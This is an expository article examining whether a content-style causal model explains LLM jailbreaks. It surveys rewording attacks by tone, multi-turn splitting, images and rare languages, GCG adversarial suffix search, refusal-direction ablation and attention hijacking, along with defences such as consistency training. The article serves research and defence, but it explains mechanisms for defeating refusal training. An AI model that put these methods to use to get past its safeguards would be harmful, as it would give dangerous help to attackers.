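# Jailbreaks that a content-style causal model does not describe

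## The content-style model and the conditions it needs

A jailbreak is any manipulation that makes a language model comply with harmful requests that it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks reword the request by putting it in another language, inside a story or in dry technical prose. One explanation for why this works separates the content of a request (what the writer asks for) from its style (how the writer words it). According to this explanation, the model learned during training to base its refusals on style as well as content, so rewording a request removes part of what made the model refuse.

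Other jailbreaks don't change the wording of the request. An attacker may add a string of characters found by a search program, fill the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, write the first words of the model's answer, or train the model further on new examples. An explanation based on wording may not cover these attacks. Whether it does depends on its assumptions, which are clearest when written as a causal graph.

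### Refusal training and the measurement of its failures

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. What it writes depends on the text in its input, the prompt, and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. Refusal training is the later stage in which the model learns to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes the likely continuation. They add harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that trains on refusals alone starts to refuse nearly everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

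*L* = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with answers).

The loss measures how improbable the desired response is under the current weights. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. The training set can be small. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The trained model complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

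The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under an attack. A person, a second language model, or a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" decides what counts as an answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which requires a common standard of success, the same kind of requests and the same number of tries. The number of tries matters a good deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would produce that figure.

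Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to attacks made through a system's prompt or settings. They think attacks that need access to the weights, or to a fine-tuning service, require a different set-up. A 60% success rate for reworded requests should therefore not go in the same ranking as a 60% success rate for a fine-tuned model.

Models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

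### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show the direct effect of one variable on another. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija et al., 2023) gives the usual definition of an effect: one variable affects another if setting the first to different values changes the probability distribution of the second. Setting a variable X to a value x is called an intervention and is written do(X = x).

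Changing a variable can give a different result from observing it. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, but nobody expects a country to win more prizes by giving its people chocolate. A third variable, perhaps prosperity, raises both. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder, and a correlation is spurious when it does not come from a direct effect of one variable on the other.

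Each node has an equation that computes its variable from the variables with arrows into it and a random term. An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. We can therefore describe an attack on a language model precisely by naming the equation that the attacker replaces.

### Content, style and the right label

The content-style model has four variables and three arrows:

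C → Y and C → X ← S

X is the text of the request, C is its content, S is its style, and Y is the correct label, "refuse" or "answer". C and S together produce X, but only C determines Y. For example, the language model should refuse a request for somebody's stolen passwords whether it is written as an order or as a limerick. The causal graph has no arrow from S to Y, so a change of style can't change what the language model should do. The language model receives only X, not C or S separately, and its weights θ turn X into a decision R to refuse or answer, which may differ from Y.

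Content and style are independent in this graph, but they become correlated once the text is known, because X is a common effect of both. Suppose that half of all requests are harmful and that, independently, half of all writers use violent figures of speech. An alarming word appears in the text if the request is harmful, if the writer uses such figures, or both. Three of the four equally frequent combinations therefore contain an alarming word, and in two of those three the request is harmful. If we also know that the writer never uses violent figures of speech, the word must come from the content, so the request is certainly harmful. If the writer does use them, the chance that the request is harmful drops to one half. Among texts with an alarming word, S therefore carries information about C, and through C about Y, although no arrow leads from S to either.

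This correlation exists only when the content is uncertain. If a reader could recover C from the full text with certainty, Y would be certain too and style would add nothing. A model that relies on a few alarming words lacks that certainty, as in the example. The graph also doesn't determine the direction of the correlation. In the example, a violent manner of speaking makes harm less likely, but the explanation of jailbreaks requires a model that refuses more when the wording is blunt.

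Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) used this graph in *CausalAdv* to explain adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. They based the graph on general knowledge of how images come about rather than inferring it from data. They then added a node E for the attacker's alteration. E depends on the image, the label and the network's weights, because the attacker searches among small alterations for the one that most increases the network's error. The graph produces ordinary images when E is zero and adversarial ones when the search sets E.

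To find out what distinguishes the two, they split the probability of a label over the possible styles s:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

and did the same for the altered images. The factor P(s | X) describes which style an image displays, and P(Y | X, s) describes how style goes together with the label. Zhang and colleagues argue that an invisible alteration can hardly change the style on display, such as a texture. That leaves the link between style and label. A network that has fitted this link does well for as long as the link holds, and the attacker constructs images for which it no longer does. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates in the networks' excessive reliance on spurious correlations between labels and style.

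Rewording a request is a different kind of attack. A jailbreaker who turns an order into a short story changes the style openly, through P(s | X), the factor that Zhang and colleagues set aside. The content-style explanation of jailbreaks applies their diagnosis, a learned link between style and label, to an attack they did not study.

Their experiments support the diagnosis only indirectly. They trained networks to keep the link similar on natural and altered images, and these networks withstood attacks better on three standard image datasets. But the method shares its idea with adversarial training, the older practice of training on attacked images, which could improve robustness whether or not the causal account is right. *CausAdv* (2024), a later paper with a similar name, argues that the method's reliance on style features limits it on data with few of them, such as handwritten digits,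 and that the graph scales poorly to high-dimensional data.

### Where the link comes from in text

Style can also become linked to a label by routes that do not pass through a common effect. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two. One is confounding. For example, book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes, so cheerfulness predicts votes. The other is selection, where the rule for admitting examples to a data set favors some combinations of style and label.

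Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, drew a causal graph for attacks on text classifiers in which style is the confounder, with arrows to both the text and the label. In their example, professional film critics use more jargon than other reviewers and also give harsher verdicts. A classifier trained on such reviews learns to associate jargon with negative verdicts, so an attacker can get a favourable review classified as negative by adding jargon to it.

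The choice of causal graph matters because a remedy built for the wrong one may fail or discard useful information. For tasks where the text determines the label, Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor unaffected by style must be statistically independent of style if confounding links style to the label. If the link is purely spurious and comes from selection, the predictor must instead be independent of style among examples with the same label.

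In refusal training, the correlation between alarming wording and refusal seems most likely to come from selection. Whoever builds the training set seeks out plainly harmful requests and takes the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so alarming wording and refusal occur together. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) gives counts for a related case, the training data of guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether another model's response is harmful. In the WildGuardMix collection, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". In another collection, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Part of this correlation is justified, since a refusal is normally harmless. But a classifier can fit such data well by recognising the wording of a refusal, so training does little to teach it to check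 what follows.

Kim and Kim found something similar in refusal training itself. They treat a prompt as semantic intent plus surface pattern, which they offer as a way of thinking, not a description of the network. They trained copies of the same model on identical requests with different responses. The copy trained on a stock refusal followed by reasons answered 39% of XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. The copy trained on the reasons alone answered 71%. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, though on another harmful set the second copy complied slightly more often, 6% against 2%. Since the requests were the same, the difference must come from the responses, and the content-style graph has no node for responses.

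### Pairs that separate content from style

Veitch and colleagues define exactly what it means for a model to rely on content alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to style if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all styles s and s′, where X(s) is the text as it would have read in style s with all else equal. This definition is hard to apply because developers observe texts, not content separated from style.

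von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that under suitable assumptions pairs of examples are enough. Give a learner many pairs that share their content and differ in style. Train it to assign both members of a pair the same representation, while spreading its representations out as much as possible overall. What it ends up representing is the content, up to an invertible map. That qualification means that the learned quantity may be a recoding of the content, as degrees Fahrenheit are a recoding of degrees Celsius. Nothing about the content is missing, and no independent information about style has got in.

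In symbols, the learner looks for a function g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the members of a pair and H is entropy, a measure of spread. If g depended on style, some pairs would receive two different representations and the squared distance would be above zero. If g ignored everything, the distance would vanish but so would the spread. The best solution keeps all of the content, because content adds spread at no cost in distance.

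The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each observation is x = f(c, s), where f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so that the observation determines both its content and its style.
- Content and style are continuous quantities, and practically every combination of them has a positive probability density.
- The members of a pair have exactly the same content.
- Every aspect of style has some chance of changing within a pair, and when it changes it can take any value in some neighbourhood of the old one.
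- The learner allots the right number of dimensions to content, has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution.

Style may depend on content here, which the graph in *CausalAdv* excludes. A larger difference is that f is invertible, which removes the uncertainty about content that the correlation between S and Y, given X, depended on. The two results from 2021 therefore do not form a single theory, because one concerns a learner that relies on style and the other concerns data that would prevent a learner from doing so. Refusal training as described above does not supply such data, because words are discrete and harmful requests do not come in matched pairs.

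Experiments with images show that what a network learns depends on how the pairs are made. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects of seven classes and made pairs by altering the images. Predicting an object's class from the learned representation scored 0.42 when the alterations changed colour, 0.14 (about chance) when they were small crops, and 1.00 when they combined both. Class was the same within every pair in all three cases, but when something easier also stayed the same, such as the background colour under cropping, the network could use that instead of class.

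The paper concludes that the choice of alterations defines what content and style are. In the theorem, "content" means only whatever the pairs hold fixed. If a developer pairs each request with its paraphrases, wording counts as style. If the developer never varies what comes after the request, the theorem gives no guarantee about that part of the input.

### A worked example

A model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. The input c is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and s is 1 for blunt wording and 0 for mild wording. The refusal score is 4c + 3s − 5, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it to a probability of refusal.

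| Request | Score | Refusal rate | Refusal rate with the weight on c at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Harmful, reworded | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Harmless, blunt | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| Harmless, mild | −5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The model refuses a blunt harmful request 88% of the time. If an attacker rewords the request so that s drops from 1 to 0, the model refuses it 27% of the time, which makes the attack success rate 73%. The content and the correct label stay the same, but the refusal rate falls because the score gives s a weight of 3. A model with the score 8c − 4, which ignores s, would refuse harmful requests 98% of the time in any wording.

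The same weight makes the model refuse harmless requests that happen to sound blunt, and here Xue and colleagues have measured a real counterpart. They took harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, remove the harm while keeping as much of the rest as it could. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before refusal training and 71% afterwards, with α at 0.2. As paraphrases moved further from the original text, the rate fell in steps to 45%. (With α at 1 it stayed above 96% throughout, but a model that refuses almost everything is not much use for studying wording.)

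However, these remainders keep subject matter as well as wording. A request about burgling an office becomes a request about lawful access to the same filing cabinet and documents. So in real data, some of what the example groups together as s is subject matter, and whoever draws the graph decides whether that counts as style.

Now suppose the request stays the same and the model changes. If the weight on c is set to zero, the blunt harmful request still has style s = 1, but its score is 3 − 5 = −2, and the model refuses it 12% of the time, exactly as often as a blunt harmless one. The refusal rate drops steeply after either the rewording or the change of weights, so a researcher who saw only refusal rates could not tell which had happened.

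### Four conditions

The content-style explanation of a jailbreak comes down to one inequality:

P(refuse | do(S = s′), C = c, θ) < P(refuse | do(S = s), C = c, θ)

In the content-style explanation, changing the style from s to s′ while holding the content and the weights fixed makes the model less likely to refuse, because of a correlation in its training data. This explanation requires four conditions.

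The **same-request condition** is that the attack leaves the content, C, unchanged. Because C causes the correct label, Y, a change in C could also change Y, and fewer refusals might then be the correct response. It would be evidence of a violation if competent readers compared the original and attacked requests and found that the user was asking for different things, or if the model's answer fulfilled only a less harmful request than the original.

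The **familiar-variation condition** is that the attack changes something that varied in the training data and was correlated there with refusal. A model cannot learn a correlation with something that never varies. We can add to the worked example a variable u, equal to 1 if the text ends in some odd string and 0 otherwise, and subtract w·u from the score. If u was 0 in every training example, all values of w fit the data equally well, so refusal training does not determine w. With w = 6, a blunt harmful request that ends in the string scores −4, and the model refuses it 2% of the time. No correlation between style and label in the training data explains this low refusal rate. An attack violates the condition if a search of the training data finds nothing like the alteration, or finds it as often among answered requests as among refused ones.

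In the graph, the decision R depends on the text and the weights, and the answer depends on R. This requires the **own-answer condition**, which is that the model writes the whole answer itself. An attacker who supplies the opening of the answer overrides the decision without having to influence its causes. In the worked example, the score would still be 2 and the probability of refusal still 88%, but the decision would no longer determine the answer. The sign of such an attack is that the model still refuses the identical request whenever it begins the answer itself.

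The last condition is the **same-weights condition**, that the attacked model has the weights it had after refusal training. The inequality compares two styles under a single θ, and the worked example breaks this condition when the weight on c goes to zero. If a model refuses a prompt before its weights change and answers the identical prompt afterward, style cannot explain the difference.

The content-style model can explain an attack that meets all four conditions, but the attack may still work in some other way. The usual classification of attacks doesn't determine which ones meet the conditions. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they operate through fine-tuning (model-level), optimise the sequence of tokens (token-level) or manipulate natural language (prompt-level). Prompt-level attacks are the natural candidates for the content-style explanation, but they can still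 fail a condition, for instance if the prompt changes what is being requested.

### Narrow and broad style

How many attacks fit the content-style model depends on how broadly "style" is defined. In the narrow sense, style is the wording, tone, language, format or framing of a request, all of which vary in ordinary text. In the broad sense, it is everything in a language model's input except the intent of the request, including meaningless suffixes and any text that an attacker has placed in the model's answer. *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad sense when it applies the theorem about pairs to a language model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each token.

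The four conditions use the narrow sense of "style". In the broad sense, a suffix counts as a change of style, but that does not put suffixes into the training data, so the familiar-variation condition is just as hard to meet. Changing a model's weights is not a change of style in either sense, because weights are not part of the input.

In terms of the graph, an adversarial suffix, which a search has fitted to a model's weights, intervenes on the text X. A many-shot prompt intervenes on the context before the request. An attacker who writes the start of the model's answer intervenes on the decision R, and one who fine-tunes the model intervenes on the weights θ.

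## Attacks that reword the request

Changing a request's tone is about the purest case of rewording. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) recast 512 harmful requests from three public collections in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, compassionate, polite, scolding and threatening. They both put each original request inside a fixed template for the tone and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request freely, with instructions to keep its meaning. They gave the results to sixteen models, mostly open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. In a final step, GPT-4.1 turned the free rewrites back into neutral prose before the target model read them.

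Averaged over the sixteen models, the attack success rates come to:

| Collection | Original | Template | Free rewrite | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% | 11% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% | 8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% | 6% |

On HarmBench, the attack success rate rose by 26 percentage points and then fell almost to where it began. The change was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, where the rate rose from 7% to 64.5% and then fell to 21%. For the largest Qwen model, it rose from 1.5% to 7% and then fell to 3%.

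In the JailbreakHub row, by contrast, neutralised requests succeed far less often than the originals, so the neutral rewrite must remove more than the tone that Panda and Rai had added. JailbreakHub draws on prompts that people had already used as jailbreaks, and GPT-4.1 presumably stripped out those older tricks as well.

The rise from 10% to 36% also partly reflects how successes were counted. On HarmBench, the curious versions individually succeeded 13.8% of the time, the fearful ones 13.2% and the compassionate ones 12.2%, while the passive-aggressive, scolding and threatening ones stayed below 3%. The mean over all eleven tones is 7.4%, which is lower than the rate for the original wording. These figures seem consistent with the 36% only if it counts a request as a success when any of its eleven versions succeeds. Eleven attempts would produce a higher success rate than one even if tone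 had no systematic effect.

The difference between tones does not have this problem. Fearful versions succeeded almost five times as often as threatening ones, with the same requests and the same number of tries. Of the 13.2 points for fearful versions, 9.7 came from requests that the models had refused in their original wording. So tone moves refusals in both directions, and hostile wording brings more of them, as the content-style explanation requires. (GPT-4.1 was rewriter, neutraliser and judge at once, but on 400 answers its verdict matched that of human annotators 92.5% of the time.)

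### Changes of structure

It is hard to vary a request's tone without adding a little meaning, but easier to vary its structure. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared inputs that carry the same message in different structures. The message could come in one conversation turn or several, as text or as pictures of text, and in English or in a language with little training data. They count two inputs as equivalent if both have the same core meaning and are equally harmful, and they want a safe response to one to guarantee a safe response to the other. They leave out attacks that give the model a competing goal, since these can change what the input means.

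The comparison of single-turn and multi-turn requests used 4,136 harmful instructions and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The average success rate was 21.0% when the instruction came in one turn and 24.1% when it came in several. These averages are close, but for Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split over several turns, and 8.3% worked only in a single turn. With pictures, the averages were further apart, at 16.4% for a single image and 28.4% for several. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave an at least partly harmful answer to 3% of requests in plain text and to 72% of the same requests shown as one picture.

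Broomfield and colleagues also tried to undo the change. Their guardrail has GPT-4o restate the input as a plain English instruction and then checks whether GPT-4o refuses the restatement. GPT-4o responds to the original input only if it didn't refuse the restatement. Against two kinds of picture attack, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. The guardrail can only add refusals, so the success rate could not rise. But GPT-4o also refused most of these requests when it read them in plain English. Checking the restatement alone, without the second chance to refuse, would have let through just 14%.

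### Training a model to ignore the wording

Neutralising changes the input and leaves the model as it was. Consistency training changes the model, so that it answers a reworded request as it answers the plain one. It uses pairs, a plain request x and a reworded version x̃. In the simplest form, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets it out, the original model answers x, and training then makes that answer y more probable after x̃ by minimising

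*L*(θ) = −log π_θ(y | x̃),

where π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text. Nobody has to write the refusals, because the model supplies them. This also means that the method copies whatever the model does with the plain request. If that behaviour is bad, training can make it worse, the danger that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes.

A second form compares hidden states instead of answers. It minimises the squared distance between the model's hidden states for x̃ and x. This is close to the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, but it uses the fixed states for the plain request instead of their entropy term.

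It is unsettled whether consistency training protects models better when it uses answers or hidden states. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that training on answers defended more strongly against jailbreaks, while training on hidden states had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), training on hidden states gave the stronger defense. An attacker that learned from its failures broke an undefended Qwen3-8B on every held-out request, but it succeeded on only 30% after training on answers and on none after training on hidden states.

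Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that the simple form teaches a model to memorise fixed answers. In their version the model being trained, the student, writes its own answer to the reworded request. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees only the plain request and scores each token of the student's answer:

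δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

Suppose the student opens with "Sure", a word to which it gives a probability of 60% and the teacher gives 1%. Then δ is log 60, about 4.1, and training lowers the student's probability of "Sure". "On-policy" means that the student always learns from answers it would currently write.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 requests from HarmBench, each paired with a jailbreak version, and tested them on 100 other requests. Without a defense, the models answered 32% to 38% of the reworded test requests. After on-policy training, they answered 0%, 0% and 1%. The older method did about as well, at 0%, 4% and 0%.

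For a harder test, they then trained an attacking model by trial and error against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests. They measured its success on the remaining requests, allowing up to 40 attempts at each.

| Model | Undefended | Simple consistency training | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

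The zero for gpt-oss-20b under the older method means little because that model had nearly stopped working. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 91% to 7%, compared with 88% after on-policy training. But on-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 81% to 59%, so "minimal" in the paper's title does not hold for every model.

These test requests were new to the models, but the kind of attack was not. All the fixed attacks, in training and in testing, are role-plays or invented scenarios from a method called PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until another complies. The attacking model in the harder test also started from PAIR examples. It could try other kinds of attack and was rewarded for whatever worked, but it was instructed to use creative framings and scenarios. The results therefore support transfer to new requests and new role-plays, but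 they are not evidence about ciphers, translations or suffixes.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested transfer over a wider range. They trained four Llama and Qwen models to prefer a safe answer over the unsafe one that the model had given under attack. They kept the test's topics and attack styles out of the training data, and attack success still fell by 10% to 30%, with most of the gain coming from the first 2,000 examples. The attack styles were not entirely separate, because ReNeLLM, a method for rewriting and embedding requests, supplied LaTeX and Python formats for training and a teaching scenario for the test. But training also included requests in the past tense and in the form of technical reports, and the test included prompts that have the model play a character without rules, so some of the transfer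 was between different families of attack.

### Whether the request stays the same

This is evidence about style only if the content stays fixed, which is doubtful for role-play. In one example from Han and colleagues, the plain request asks for a script for a phishing scam, and the reworded one asks for a film scene in which a scammer calls a victim. Films contain such scenes, and a reader could reasonably think that a model should write one but leave out anything a real fraudster could use. If so, the right answer has changed along with the wording, and the same-request condition fails. Training the model to treat the two requests alike would then teach it to refuse some legitimate fiction.

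The scoring limits this problem but does not remove it. A judge model receives the original harmful request and rates how specific and convincing the answer is, and Han and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the score is at least 0.75 out of 1. A vague scene should fail that test, and an answer that passes probably contains what the plain request asked for, whatever story surrounds it. So the attacked model did give harmful help, but perhaps because the stated purpose led it to misinterpret the request, which is a different failure from reacting to the phrasing.

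There is some direct evidence that the effect of role-play depends on its meaning. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examined personas, which are descriptions of a character for the model to adopt. With the model and the attack held fixed, a persona trait's effect on attack success stayed much the same when the description was paraphrased. If particular words were responsible, paraphrasing should have changed the effect. A persona is still framing, and so style in the narrow sense, but the model seems to react to what the framing means.

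Changing the tone raises the same difficulty, though to a lesser degree. Someone who asks fearfully how a poison works may sound like a possible victim, and a free rewrite can easily add such a hint. Panda and Rai's templates are a stricter test because they keep the original request inside the frame. They raised success on HarmBench to 20%, not 36%. Comparing one turn with several is an even stricter test.

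Translations and ciphers keep a request's meaning for a reader who can decode them, but the model may be unable to. Broomfield and colleagues found that the models they tested properly understood only 2.8% of Welsh or Tamil instructions presented as pictures, compared with 44.8% of those presented as text. A low attack success rate in such a format can therefore mean that the model did not understand the request.

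### Learned correlation or missing coverage

If a reworded request keeps its meaning but the model refuses it less often, the content-style model attributes the change to a learned correlation between wording and refusal. A rival explanation is that pre-training taught the model to read the new form, but refusal training did not cover it. Broomfield and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, a term from earlier work. In the worked example, it corresponds to the variable u, whose weight refusal training leaves undetermined.

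Translation into rare languages looks more like missing coverage. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) put 572 translated harmful requests to three models in each of fourteen languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%, and the paper attributes this to an absence of refusal ability in that language. A correlation could produce the same numbers, if the training data held harmless Yoruba requests with helpful answers and no harmful ones. Only the training data could settle it. (Nor does compliance prove that the model missed the harm, since a model can recognise harm and still not refuse.)

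A learned correlation is easier to see when a form of wording makes models refuse too much. One Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of the harmless requests that Broomfield and colleagues had encoded in pictures. They suggest that the model learned to connect encoding with refusal because ciphers are more common in safety training than in ordinary text. Missing coverage would not explain these refusals. Panda and Rai found that hostile tones bring more refusals than fearful ones, which fits the same pattern, but they did not examine any model's training data.

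Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles in the training data from one to twelve and found no significant overall gain, while the number of examples mattered more. If models learned to refuse only the forms they were trained on, more styles should have helped a good deal. Refusal therefore seems to spread beyond those forms when a request is reworded in a well-covered language, though the Yoruba case shows that it does not spread everywhere.

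### Three signs of a style effect

Both explanations predict that wording matters, so a drop in refusals can't decide between them. It takes three observations together to make a good case that an attack works through style:

- **Rewording alone causes it.** The refusal rate changes when the wording changes and the request, the model and the number of tries do not.
- **Undoing the rewording removes it.** With the plain wording back, refusals return to about their old level. If they go far beyond it, as on JailbreakHub, the repair has removed something else too.
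- **Invariance training transfers to new wordings.** A model that has learned to disregard some wordings also disregards others that it never met, preferably from a different family, and still answers harmless requests written in the same way.

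## Optimized adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request without changing the request's wording. The string usually means nothing to a human reader. A computer program finds the string by searching, and most research uses a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

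### How the search works

The search starts from a harmful request x and an opening a that agrees to it, such as "Sure, here is". It looks for the suffix s that maximises

log π_θ(a | x, s),

the log probability that a model with weights θ begins its answer with a. The program can't try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens. It therefore uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the probability would respond to small changes in the input, to pick out promising replacements for single tokens. It tests a sample of these, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Training uses gradients too, but it changes the weights and keeps the text fixed.

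The search needs the weights but not the training data, so a suffix doesn't have to match any correlation between wording and refusal in that data. As in the worked example, refusal training leaves the weight w of an odd string undetermined. A real model can take an enormous number of such strings as input, and the search finds one whose w happens to be large.

Three of the four conditions seem to hold. The prompt still contains the full request, the model writes the whole answer itself, and its weights stay the same. The familiar-variation condition is doubtful, since a search of the training data would find nothing like the suffix.

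### The refusal direction

To study what a suffix does inside a model, researchers needed a way to tell from its hidden states whether it is about to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple one. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its hidden states at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow the user's text and signal the start of the model's turn. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

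r = (mean hidden state, harmful) − (mean hidden state, harmless)

Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

They then intervened on it. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each hidden state h its component along r:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this led the models to answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding r had the opposite effect. With r added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

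Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, using 128 harmful requests that the model refuses. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last template token, hidden states aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

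The random strings are a control because they were just as unfamiliar to the model as the optimized suffixes, but the model still refused. This counts against the simplest form of the missing-coverage explanation, in which refusal fails on any input unlike the examples in refusal training.

Arditi and colleagues traced the drop to attention, the step in which a model updates the hidden state at one token with information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. In the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction, the last template token normally attends to the request. With the adversarial suffix, it attends mostly to the suffix, and the heads contribute much less to the refusal direction.

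This result is for one suffix on one small model, and the paper doesn't present it as a full explanation. The paper also leaves open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing hidden states along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

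Jailbreaks can affect either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction. According to *HARC* (2026), the persona prompt DAN suppresses the refusal direction in the prompt's hidden states and leaves harmfulness intact, whereas PAIR's role-plays lower harmfulness while the refusal direction stays active. *HARC* doesn't show which direction suffixes affect, but Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. So a low reading on the refusal direction doesn't mean that the suffix made the request look harmless.

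Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined how harm and refusal are connected in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, few of which are active at once. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed features for particular kinds of harm, refusal feature activity fell by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%, respectively. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features, and an attack could work by suppressing either.

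Their suffix results are less useful here because the suffixes were framings, which count as style in the narrow sense. GCG did not work on their two models, so they used readable suffixes containing words such as "fictional". These suppressed the refusal features by 72% and 35%.

### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, did get GCG to work on Gemma 2 2B, and they tested the attention explanation on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0.65 as the threshold for success. A suffix's universality is the share of the 741 requests it works on. Most suffixes still had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached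 20% to 60%.

The low success rate of a typical suffix may explain why Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on the same model. Testing only a few suffixes with a strict judge could easily produce almost no successes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and, in every layer, stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed when the template tokens were blocked. Blocking other groups, such as the opening words of the answer, made attacks fail only occasionally. The attacks therefore depend mainly on information that moves out of the suffix before the model starts writing.

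The evidence suggests that the suffix does more than get the model to write "Sure". When the answer was forced to begin with "Sure" while the path was blocked, nearly all the attacks still failed. When an entire agreeing opening was supplied, blocking the path still defeated over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. In some of the failed attacks in the collection, the model agreed in its first sentence and refused in its second.

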